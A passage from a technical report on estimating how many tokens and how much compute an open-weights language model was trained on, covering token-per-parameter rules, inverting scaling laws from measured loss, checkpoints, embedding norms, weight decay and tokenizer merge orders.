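Six of the seven models from 2024 to 2026 with 8 billion parameters or more processed between 14.8 and 17 trillion tokens, although their total parameter counts differ by a factor of more than 80. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which predate Chinchilla, similarly all trained on close to 300 billion tokens. In both periods, developers seem to have chosen D based on the text they had and the conventions of the time, and to have used about the same amount for models of every size. Interconnects draws the lesson from Llama 3 that a developer should train on all the data it has or fall behind.

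A model's release date and developer are therefore better clues to D than its size, but they are still rough. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for a model of the same size a year earlier.

### Which N to use for a mixture-of-experts model

A dense model has one ratio of training tokens to parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model has two, one for total parameters and one for active parameters, and they can differ widely. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion total parameters, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal, and 400 for each of its 37 billion active parameters, which looks heavily overtrained.

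An outsider who applied the rule to DeepSeek-V3 would get very different answers depending on the choice:

| N used for the token estimate | N used for compute | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total | 13.4 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | Active | 13.4 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Active | Active | 0.74 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's declared tokens | Active | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

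The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 330 and fall on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25. The second row comes close to the declared figure only by luck. The same calculation for Trinity Large gives 8 trillion tokens, less than half of the 17 trillion it processed in training, and using its active parameters instead gives 0.26 trillion.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameter count is the right N for estimating compute, but neither the active nor the total count is well supported for estimating tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio of tokens to parameters from dense models, and they note that an earlier study of mixture-of-experts models may have underestimated the benefit of that design because it kept the number of training tokens fixed.

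### Whether the rule still gives a minimum

One could still use the rule as a floor instead of an estimate. Overtraining only pushes the ratio up, so a model should have processed at least 20 tokens per parameter. This makes economic sense, because a model trained far below the compute-optimal ratio costs more to train and run than a smaller model of the same quality. Sardana and colleagues confirmed in their own runs that training below 20 tokens per parameter uses compute less efficiently. Every open model in the table is also above 20.

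But the floor reflects how sensible developers have trained models since 2022 and is not a property of the weights. Older models fall well below it. GPT-3 processed about a twelfth of the tokens that the rule requires, and Megatron-Turing NLG about a fortieth, because their developers were following the best advice available at the time. A developer today could also fall below the floor because it ran short of text in a particular language, stopped a run early, or wanted to test a large architecture with little compute.

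Whether it holds also depends on the version of the rule. The formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives roughly 30 trillion tokens for 405 billion parameters, about twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Under that formula, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below the minimum, even though Meta considered it approximately compute-optimal.

For mixture-of-experts models, a floor on token count based on total parameters is unreliable. DeepSeek-V3's token count exceeds that floor by only 10 percent. If DeepSeek had doubled the number of experts and kept the training data the same, the ratio would have dropped to about 11 tokens per total parameter. A floor based on active parameters is much safer, but for DeepSeek-V3 it is 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the declared token count.

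For small dense models, the floor is probably correct but so low that it is nearly useless. For Qwen3-8B it is 160 billion tokens, while the model processed 36 trillion. The rule puts a dense model over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the model has more than about 290 billion parameters, the size at which 120N² passes it. Llama 3.1 405B and Megatron-Turing NLG are both above that size. The rule is right about Llama 3.1 405B, but it gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Megatron-Turing NLG, whose declared tokens imply about 9 × 10^23.

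## Estimating tokens from a model's loss

A model's loss, its average error on a text, falls as the model trains on more tokens. Anyone with the released weights can run the model on any text and compute its loss to several decimal places. If a formula links loss to the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, they can use the measured loss and N to solve for D.

### Solving the scaling law for D

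The best-known formula is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The size term, A / N^a, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The token term, B / D^b, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) by training many models and finding the values that best match the results.

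To find D, subtract E and the size term from the measured loss. What remains is the token term, and rearranging it gives

D = (B / (L − E − A / N^a))^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues report the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Comments in their paper's source files give the more precise values E = 1.6934, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, with A and B unchanged, and *Chinchilla Scaling* reproduces them.

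For a model like Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the precise constants give a size term of 0.178 and a token term of 0.072, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.6934 + 0.178 + 0.072, or about 1.944 nats. This is a prediction, not a measurement of Llama 3 8B. Solving the formula for the token count at this loss gives 15 trillion with the precise constants and about 19 trillion with the rounded ones.

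Only the token term depends on D, and it makes up less than 4 percent of the loss. An outsider has to estimate it by subtracting two much larger quantities from the measured loss, so a small error in any of the three causes a large relative error in the token term.

### How an error in the loss affects D

A 1 percent increase in D lowers the token term by about b percent. For small errors, it follows that

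relative change in D ≈ −(change in L) / (b × token term)

In the example, b times the token term is about 0.0206, so an error of 0.001 nats in the loss changes the estimate of D by about 5 percent, and an error of 0.01 changes it by about half. Larger errors require the full formula. If the measured loss is 0.02 nats (1 percent) too high, the token term comes out as 0.092 instead of 0.072, and the estimate of D is 6.4 trillion. If the loss is 0.02 nats too low, the token term comes out as 0.052, and the estimate is 47 trillion, about seven times as large.

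The table repeats the calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model with four token counts, which come from the 20-to-1 rule, the first LLaMA 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

| True D (trillions) | Token term (nats) | Estimate if loss is 0.02 too high (trillions) | Estimate if loss is 0.02 too low (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.264 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.072 | 6.4 | 47 |
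| 36 | 0.056 | 12 | 167 |

The method works acceptably for a model trained on 160 billion tokens but badly for one trained on 15 trillion, because each additional token lowers the loss less than the one before. Recent small models are heavily overtrained, so the method works worst on them.

With 8 billion parameters, the formula also sets a minimum loss of 1.871, which the model would approach with unlimited tokens. If the measured loss is below this minimum, the formula gives no token count. In the example, an error of 0.072 nats is enough to cause this.

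### Which constants to use

Uncertainty in the constants changes the predicted loss by more than 0.02 nats for models this large. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their results as a table, so the team recovered 240 data points from a figure, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01 nats. The best fit to these points was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

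For an 8-billion-parameter model, these constants give a floor of 1.990. The example's loss of 1.944 is below that floor, so the equation has no solution for the number of tokens. With the refitted constants, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens should have a loss of 2.022. Using the original constants with that loss would give an estimate of only 1.1 trillion tokens.

The refit describes Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments better. One of their lead authors confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This also explains their very narrow confidence interval for how fast the best model size grows with compute. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector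 Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published figure again and got an interval more than forty times as wide as the original, close to Epoch AI's. It still found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best split between parameters and tokens is therefore much better established than the individual constants, but solving for D requires the constants.

The two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss within the range of the experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 2.355 and the refitted ones 2.372. The gap widens to 0.079 nats at 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is 30 times as many tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues used in any run. The refit's margin of error is also large at this scale. The standard error of E is 0.03, about as large as the entire token term,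 though errors in the other constants would partly offset an error in E.

A third set of constants comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the same formula, with a and b set equal, to 54 runs on C4, a public collection of web pages. The table compares all three sets for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Constants | Floor (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) | Token term (nats) | Estimated D for an error of 0.02 either way (trillions) |
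|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.871 | 1.944 | 0.072 | 6.4 to 47 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.990 | 2.022 | 0.032 | 3.9 to 233 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 2.037 | 2.070 | 0.034 | 4.0 to 196 |

In the second and third rows, the floor is higher than the predicted loss in the row above.

Fitting the formula to longer runs would help, but the constants depend on which runs the fit includes. When Sardana and colleagues fitted it to their own models, E was 0.17 using only the runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and 1.45 using all their runs, which went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. None of the fitted curves matched the longest runs of their smallest model, so the form of the equation may be wrong at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Constants from short runs exaggerate the benefit of extra tokens, so an outsider who used them on an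 overtrained model would underestimate D.

### What the method assumes

Even perfect constants would apply only to models trained in the same way as those used to fit them. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (Su, Tian et al., 2024) confirmed that one form of scaling law holds for models of up to 33 billion parameters, but found that its constants vary greatly with the training data, tokenizer, training sequence length and model configuration. Solving for D therefore assumes that the released model matches the models used to fit the constants in all of these respects.

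Changing the training data can alter the loss by more than the whole token term, which is 3.7 percent of the loss in the example. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collects comparisons from earlier studies. Removing duplicate text from the training data lowered the loss of Pythia models by about 5 percent. In another study, training on a different kind of text changed the loss by about 10 percent, and different mixtures of the same sources changed it by up to 6 percent. A developer with cleaner data could reach a loss below the minimum the formula allows for a model of that size.

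The exponent b may also depend on the data. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs and concluded that the smooth overall curve mainly reflects how many tokens a model learns at each stage of training. If so, a corpus with a different mix of easy and hard tokens would give a differently shaped curve.

An outsider rarely knows enough about the training data to correct for any of this. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their recommended split of compute between model size and training tokens was nearly the same for C4 and computer code, but the loss itself varies widely between kinds of text.

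**Evaluation text.** An outsider has to choose the text on which to measure the loss, and that choice affects the loss far more than D does. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the loss that a 2.7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would have on seven kinds of text, including 0.69 for code from GitHub, 1.36 for scientific papers, 1.63 for Wikipedia and 2.03 for books. The text should have the same mixture as the training data, but a weights-only release doesn't disclose that mixture. The model should also not have seen the text. If some of it was in the training data, the loss will be too low and the estimate of D too high.

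Loss also depends on the tokenizer, because it is an average per token and tokenizers split text differently. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting loss in bits per byte of text. Hoffmann and colleagues give 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla on a collection of web pages, which equals 1.85 nats per token if a token averages 4 bytes and 2.08 if it averages 4.5. An outsider can measure the average bytes per token with the released tokenizer, so this conversion is easy, but the constants also have to be converted from the tokenizer used in the original experiments.

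Developers can reach the same loss with different numbers of tokens by changing training settings such as the batch size, which the released files don't include. Larger batches give a more accurate direction for each step, so training takes fewer steps, but it uses more tokens. Su and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. At the critical batch size, which they consider a good compromise between time and compute, a model needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. At three times that size, it needs four times the minimum.

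Loss also depends on the learning rate schedule and the optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models performed clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the actual run, and that models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with its predecessor, Adam. A mistake in the code can affect loss more than all of these. According to Choshen and colleagues, the Pythia developers released two versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, from before and after they fixed inconsistencies in the code, and the versions differ in loss by 40 percent.

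For a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider must also decide whether N in the size term counts only the active parameters or all of them. With the unrounded original constants, DeepSeek-V3's size term is 0.106 for its 37 billion active parameters and 0.040 for all 671 billion. The difference of 0.066 is nearly as large as the model's token term.

**Post-training.** The formula describes pretraining only. Post-training tends to raise the loss on ordinary text, which makes the model appear to have trained on fewer tokens. In the example, a rise of 0.05 nats would reduce the estimate from 15 trillion to 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers sometimes also release the base model, in which case an outsider should measure its loss instead.

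The formula also assumes that the developer started from random weights. Xia and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B to a smaller size and trained the result further. Its loss on GitHub code was better than they expected from a model of that size trained from scratch, while its loss on C4 was much worse. An outsider would therefore estimate a higher token count D from the code than from C4's web pages. Such a disagreement could be a sign that a model has an unusual history, although an unusual mixture of training data could also cause it.

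### Newer training methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given loss with less compute, and most of these make the formula overestimate D if its constants are old. Suppose better data or a better optimizer makes each token as useful as two in the original experiments. A model that processed 7.5 trillion tokens would then have the loss of one that processed 15 trillion, and the formula would return 15 trillion. This is the number of effective tokens by 2022 standards, so using it in 6ND would overestimate the compute.

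Improvements that make better use of parameters inflate the token estimate in a less obvious way. Suppose a new architecture lets a model with 8 billion parameters perform like an older one with 10 billion. This lowers the size term by only 0.013 nats, but an outsider who doesn't know about the improvement will attribute the lower loss to longer training and estimate 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

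The change in how developers split compute between parameters and tokens is an exception. It doesn't distort the estimate of D, because the equation already includes the model's actual size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split to Hoffmann and colleagues'.

An outsider could try to keep the constants current by training small models with the newest methods. Su and colleagues estimated their constants from models with 1 to 60 million parameters, then predicted the loss of models hundreds of times larger. But a weights-only release would give the outsider the architecture and tokenizer, not the training data.

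### Fits to released models

Developers often publish several sizes of a model trained in the same way, so one can also fit the formula to the released models. Xia and colleagues did this with Llama 2 to estimate the loss a smaller Llama 2 model would have reached on each kind of text, as a target for their pruned models. Measuring the loss of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions on held-out text took less than four GPU-hours.

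All three versions had processed the same 2 trillion tokens, so their token terms were identical. Xia and colleagues therefore combined E and the token term into one constant and solved for that constant, A and a. This works for predicting the loss of another Llama 2 size, but it can't be used to estimate D, because the fit doesn't show how much of the constant is the token term. Fitting three unknowns to three models also leaves no data to test the fit, and Xia and colleagues warn that their predictions may be biased.

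They add that five models trained on different numbers of tokens would be enough to estimate all five constants. But an outsider would need to know those token counts to do the fit. This could help estimate the count for one undisclosed model in a family whose other members have published counts, provided that the developer didn't change the data or training method between them.

Choshen and colleagues tested how well scaling laws predict loss. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to records of 485 models and compared each law's prediction for the largest model in a family with that model's actual loss. The typical best error was 4 percent. They doubt that researchers can do much better, since training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5 percent.

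These were predictions of loss from a known token count, which is easier than estimating the token count from loss. In the example, a 4 percent error in loss is 0.078 nats, more than the whole token term. If the measured loss were too high by that amount, the estimate of D would be 1.2 trillion tokens, and if it were too low by that amount, there would be no solution. Loss could still rule out some token counts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the original constants give a loss 0.19 nats, or about 10 percent, higher after 160 billion tokens than after 15 trillion, so an outsider with well-matched constants and text could tell those two apart.

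Choshen and colleagues also found that the constants differ greatly between model families, but that a law from one family sometimes works for another. They took the constants of the size term from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and estimated the rest from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. This predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent. For Meta's OPT family, the same approach predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model with an error of 37 percent when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, and 15 percent when they started from a 30-billion-parameter one. Even the OLMo result would be too imprecise for estimating D, because 1 percent of the example's loss is about 0.02 nats, which gives the range from 6.4 to 47 trillion tokens.

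### Checkpoints and loss curves

An outsider with only the final checkpoint can measure one loss and knows N, but doesn't know D or the five constants. Every estimate of D therefore depends on constants taken from other models.

A release with intermediate checkpoints is much more informative, mostly because the developer usually labels them. Pythia's checkpoints are numbered by training step, up to 143,000. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) gives about 206 billion tokens for the first 98,000 steps, or 2.1 million per step. At that rate, the whole run processed about 300 billion tokens, an estimate that doesn't require a scaling law.

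An outsider can't estimate a run's token count from its checkpoints' losses unless they know the token count of at least one checkpoint. Suppose they have ten evenly spaced checkpoints without step numbers, and they plot each one's loss against x, the fraction of the run completed. The token term is B / (xD)^b, which equals (B / D^b) × x^(−b). They can estimate b and the combined quantity B / D^b from the curve, but they can't separate B from D, so a run of 1 trillion tokens and a run of 10 trillion could produce exactly the same curve.

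If such checkpoints exist and only the final token count is missing, the outsider can fit the token term to the checkpoints with known counts and solve for the final one. The tokenizer, the evaluation text, E and the size term are the same for every checkpoint, so most of the problems described above disappear. The learning rate remains a problem, because lowering it towards the end of a run makes the loss drop faster than the fit to earlier checkpoints predicts, and the estimated final count would then be too high.

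Choshen and colleagues found that scaling laws are considerably more accurate when fit to losses from intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses. They recommend discarding the earliest checkpoints. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. They also found that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its training.

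A loss curve published in a technical report may give D directly if its horizontal axis shows tokens. If the axis shows steps, an outsider also needs the batch size, and if it shows only the percentage of the run completed, the problem is the same as with unlabelled checkpoints. If the developer also identifies the evaluation text, an outsider can check the developer's account by measuring the released model's loss on that text and comparing it with the loss at the end of the curve. A large mismatch would suggest that the weights come from a different run or that the developer trained them further.

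Outsiders could also measure how much the loss rises when they round a model's weights to fewer bits. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* found that this rise grows with the number of training tokens, D, roughly as D^0.53 across Pythia's checkpoints. E and the size term would cancel because outsiders would measure the loss before and after rounding on the same model and text. A 10 percent error in the rise would change the estimate of D by only about 20 percent. But outsiders would also need the constant that multiplies D^0.53. Pythia's constant comes from checkpoints whose token counts are public, and it may not apply to a model with a different architecture or training method.

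### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Benchmark scores are a possible substitute for loss. They are easier to find, don't depend on the tokenizer, and follow loss closely within one family of models. Gadre and colleagues found that they could predict a model's average error rate across a set of tasks from its loss. Sardana and colleagues found a tight correlation between loss and the average score over several dozen tasks, with scores improving faster per unit of loss as the loss got lower. The correlation was weaker for individual categories of tasks, partly because small models scored no better than chance on many of them.

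To estimate D from a benchmark score, an outsider would have to convert the score into a loss and then solve for D, and the conversion adds its own error to the estimate. The conversion also has to be derived from models trained in a similar way. Post-training can raise scores without any additional pretraining, especially if the developer includes tasks that resemble the benchmark.

Xia and colleagues' comparison of small models shows that the link between performance and D can be weak across families. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, averaged 50.0 on 11 tasks. Pythia-1.4B averaged 48.9 with a tenth as many tokens, though its slightly larger size helped. Xia and colleagues' own 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7, while a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 55.7. They had used about 50 billion tokens, in addition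 to the 2 trillion Meta had used to train the Llama 2 model they pruned, but an outsider judging by the scores would guess that they had used more than 1 trillion.

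## Traces of training data in weights and tokenizers

The embedding table and the tokenizer in a weights-only release depend on the training text more directly than the loss does. The norm of a token's row in the embedding table depends partly on how often the token appeared in training. The order of the tokenizer's tokens depends on how common certain character sequences were in some collection of text. Researchers have inferred a good deal from both, but mostly about proportions, such as the share of the text that was computer code, whereas estimating D requires an absolute number.

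### Embedding norms

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in training. Models can behave strangely when a user types one of them. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for such under-trained tokens in the weights of about two dozen models.

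When a token appears in a training batch, training updates that token's row in the embedding table. Otherwise, the row changes only through weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Rows for rare tokens therefore stay near their small starting values or shrink, while rows for common tokens usually grow. Land and Bartolo measured the size of each row by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

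"Fishing for Magikarp" used OLMo v1.7 7B, whose developers supplied token counts, to test whether embedding norms show how often tokens appeared in training. The norm correlated strongly with each token's count in the first epoch, across ten orders of magnitude. When prompted to repeat individual tokens, the model failed on 175 of the 993 that looked most under-trained. Running the same test on all 49,575 eligible tokens found only 16 more failures.

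Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate token frequencies from norms without a developer's counts. They studied the 256 byte tokens, one for each possible byte, which let a tokenizer spell out any character that has no token of its own. Half represent ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Another 115, the high bytes, occur as pieces of other characters, and the remaining 13 can't occur in valid text.

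As a baseline, they used the vocabulary table's padding rows, which no text can select. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows, with a median norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models they examined, the 13 bytes that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 had norms far below those of trained tokens, but the other 115 high bytes did not.

They estimated how often a model was trained on the high bytes by using ordinary tokens as a calibration curve. They tokenized 540 megabytes of public text, assumed a mixture of languages, code and other sources, and calculated each token's share of all tokens. For each high byte, they found the ordinary tokens with nearly the same norm and took their median share. The table compares these estimates with the high bytes' own shares in the public text.

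| Model | Median share estimated from norms (per million tokens) | Median share in public text (per million tokens) | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 36 | 41 | 1.1 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 20 | about 50 times |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1.5 | 93 | about 60 times |

In the paper's units, where one dex is a factor of ten, the errors range from 0.05 to 1.8 dex.

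The two large errors occur because the calibration curve rises with token frequency and then falls. In Qwen3.5-9B, the norm peaks at 0.96 at about 6 occurrences per million tokens and falls to 0.79 for the most common tokens. A norm of 0.85 could therefore belong to a rare token or a very common one. The high bytes were on the falling side, and the method wrongly estimated them to be rare. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to training pulling the most frequent tokens towards a shared average direction. Qwen3.8-27B has the same vocabulary, but its norms start to fall only at about 100 occurrences per million, so the tokenizer doesn't cause the fall.

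Even the good result for MiniMax is weaker than it looks, because the comparison figure is itself an estimate. Zhang and colleagues tried six plausible mixtures of training text, and the high bytes' combined share of MiniMax's tokens ranged from 0.31 to 3.4 percent, a factor of 11. The result agreed to within about 12 percent under one of the six mixtures, which is partly luck.

### Why norms give shares and not totals

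The number of times a model processed a token in training is

n = p × D

where p is the token's share of all tokens processed. The calibration curve relates norms to p, so a norm can only be converted into p. If the developer had trained twice as long on the same mixture, every n would double and every p would stay the same. The norms might change, but the calibration curve comes from the same model and would change with them.

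To get D from this equation, an outsider needs the absolute count of at least one token with a nonzero share. The count for the padding rows is known to be zero, but it would be zero for any D.

Zhang and colleagues therefore report most of their results as counts per trillion tokens. Qwen3.8 has no published total, so they calculate its absolute counts using the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the earlier Qwen3. On that assumption, a typical high byte appeared about 680 million times. If the true total were 18 trillion, the count would be 340 million, and their method cannot determine which total is correct.

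A token that came from a single public document is hard to use for estimating D, even if its count is known, because its share of the training text is probably too small to read from a calibration curve. Land and Bartolo traced several StarCoder2 tokens to individual documents in the text used to build its tokenizer. A token that occurred 1,000 times in 15 trillion would have a share of about 7 × 10^-11, some 80 times smaller than the lowest share on the calibration curve for Qwen3.8-27B. Even if the share were known, dividing the token's count in one copy of the corpus by it would give the number of unique tokens, which equals D only if the developer went through the text once.

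One could also calibrate norms against absolute counts in an open model such as OLMo and apply the result to a different model. This would work only if the same count produced the same norm in both models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 to 1.11 while frequency rises by a factor of about 30,000, so doubling a token's count adds only about 0.02. The median norms of ordinary tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by 0.04, although the models share a vocabulary. An outsider who ignored their other differences, such as width, would conclude from this gap that one had trained on three or four times as many tokens as the other.

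### Weight decay as a clock

The padding rows might still contain information about the length of training. No text ever selects them, so in a model with separate input and output tables, weight decay is the only thing that changes the input rows. In the common form of weight decay, each step multiplies a row by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay setting. After many steps,

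final norm ≈ starting norm × e^(−S)

where S is the sum of that product over all steps. An outsider who knew the starting norm, the learning rate and the weight decay could solve for the number of steps.

Qwen3.8-27B can serve as a trial case. Its padding rows have 5,120 numbers each and a norm of 0.2277. Suppose that the learning rate averaged 10^-4 and the weight decay was 0.1, so that each step shrank the rows by 0.001 percent. The answer then depends on the standard deviation of the random starting values:

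- If it was 0.02, the starting norm was about 1.43 and the run lasted about 184,000 steps.
- If it was 0.006, the starting norm was about 0.43 and the run lasted about 63,000 steps.
- If it was 0.0032, the rows have barely shrunk and the norm gives no useful estimate of the run's length.

The first two values come from DeepSeek's configuration file and technical report for the same model, so an outsider can't rely on a configuration file to choose between them. Converting steps to tokens also requires the batch size. With 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, 63,000 steps come to about 1 trillion tokens. With DeepSeek-V3's batches of 15,360 such sequences, 184,000 steps come to about 12 trillion. This range leaves out uncertainty about the learning rate and weight decay, and halving either would double the number of steps.

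Estimating training length from unused embedding rows doesn't work for every model. According to Land and Bartolo, the software used for Pythia applies weight decay only to parameters that a training step uses, so unused rows would keep their starting values however long training lasted. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and v1.7 applied it to the embeddings. Land and Bartolo add that developers often document this choice poorly. Developers can also overwrite the rows. In MiniCPM5-2B, which has no padding rows, the rows for 478 reserved tokens are exactly zero.

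### Data mixtures from tokenizers

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with text split into single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring pieces, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It then recounts and merges again until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer file lists these merges in order, because the software needs the order to split new text.

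Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realized that every merge puts a limit on the mixture of text behind the tokenizer. Suppose that in a million characters of English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 25,000 times and a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 10 times. In a million characters of code, suppose the counts are 4,000 and 20,000. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been more common in the mixture as a whole. With a fraction c of code, this means

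20,000c + 10(1 − c) ≥ 4,000c + 25,000(1 − c)

so c must be at least 61 percent. Thousands of merges, each compared with every pair that lost, narrow the possible mixtures down much further. The real text and the researchers' samples never match exactly, so Hayase and colleagues look for the mixture that breaks these inequalities by the smallest total amount.

The inequalities still hold if every count is multiplied by ten, so a tokenizer trained on 10 gigabytes of text would have the same merges as one trained on 10 terabytes of the same mixture, apart from sampling noise. The merge order therefore can't show how much text the tokenizer was trained on, let alone how much the model was trained on.

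The method estimates proportions very accurately under good conditions. Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture, each on 10 gigabytes of text. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy also depends on counting pairs in text similar to the tokenizer's training data. When they used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

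Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate each token's share of a hidden corpus. This team, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, is not the one that studied embedding norms. BPE tokenizers generally number their tokens in merge order, so common tokens tend to have low numbers. The team built tokenizers from text in four languages and four subject areas, plotted each token's share against its number on logarithmic scales, and found similar shapes in all eight plots. Their method fits several straight lines through such a plot for known text and averages the lines' predictions, giving more weight to lines that pass close to many known tokens with similar numbers.

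Across many settings in controlled tests, the lowest average relative errors were 3.00 percent for individual tokens and 3.08 percent for whole categories of text. On the tokenizer of SmolLM, whose developers published the training text, the errors were about 5.7 percent for tokens and 6 percent for categories, compared with 9.1 percent for Hayase and colleagues' method.

### When the tokenizer and the model saw different text

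These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For the original LLaMA, Hayase and colleagues estimate that 23 percent of the tokenizer's text was books and 11 percent was web pages. Meta reported that about 82 percent of the model's training data came from two web collections and 4.5 percent from books. The researchers attribute the difference to Meta building the tokenizer mainly from books, which use a more standard vocabulary.

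Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so only the last 27,744 depend on Meta's choice of text. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the text used to learn those merges was 48 percent non-English and 30 percent code. Meta described the model's training data as more than 5 percent non-English, so the added merges seem to reflect which languages Meta wanted the tokenizer to handle better rather than how much text it had in them.

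Developers also reuse tokenizers across models with different D, which confirms that a tokenizer can't be used to estimate D. Llama 2 7B has the same tokenizer as LLaMA 7B, but Meta trained it on about twice as many tokens. Pythia and OLMo both use the tokenizer of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, but Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo-1B on 3 trillion.

Embedding norms can help an outsider detect a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was trained on the Pile, as was Pythia. With this tokenizer, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 under-trained tokens out of 993 candidates in a Pythia model, but 178 out of 993 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which trained on different text. Finding many under-trained tokens is therefore a reason not to assume that the model and tokenizer trained on the same mixture.

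### Dataset size from fine-tuning weights

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, estimated the absolute size of a fine-tuning dataset directly from weights. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, after fine-tuning it on small sets of pictures with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices for each layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. The released LoRA files therefore contain the exact change that fine-tuning made.

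With the other training settings held constant, the weights changed more in models trained on fewer images, probably because a model overfits faster when it sees the same few pictures repeatedly. The method describes the change in each layer by its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix of changes stretches its input in different directions. For each layer of a new model, it finds the most similar known model and takes that model's dataset size as a prediction. The most common prediction across the layers becomes the estimate.

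The full collection included 2,350 fine-tuned models. In the main experiments, the predictor learned from 75 to 90 of them and was tested on models fine-tuned on other image sets:

| Dataset sizes to choose from | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 images | 69 percent | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images | 86 percent | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images | 92 percent | 41.8 images |

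The average errors are small partly because the method chooses from a short list of training set sizes, which always included the right answer in the tests. It could not return 25 for a model trained on 25 images, because 25 is not on the list.

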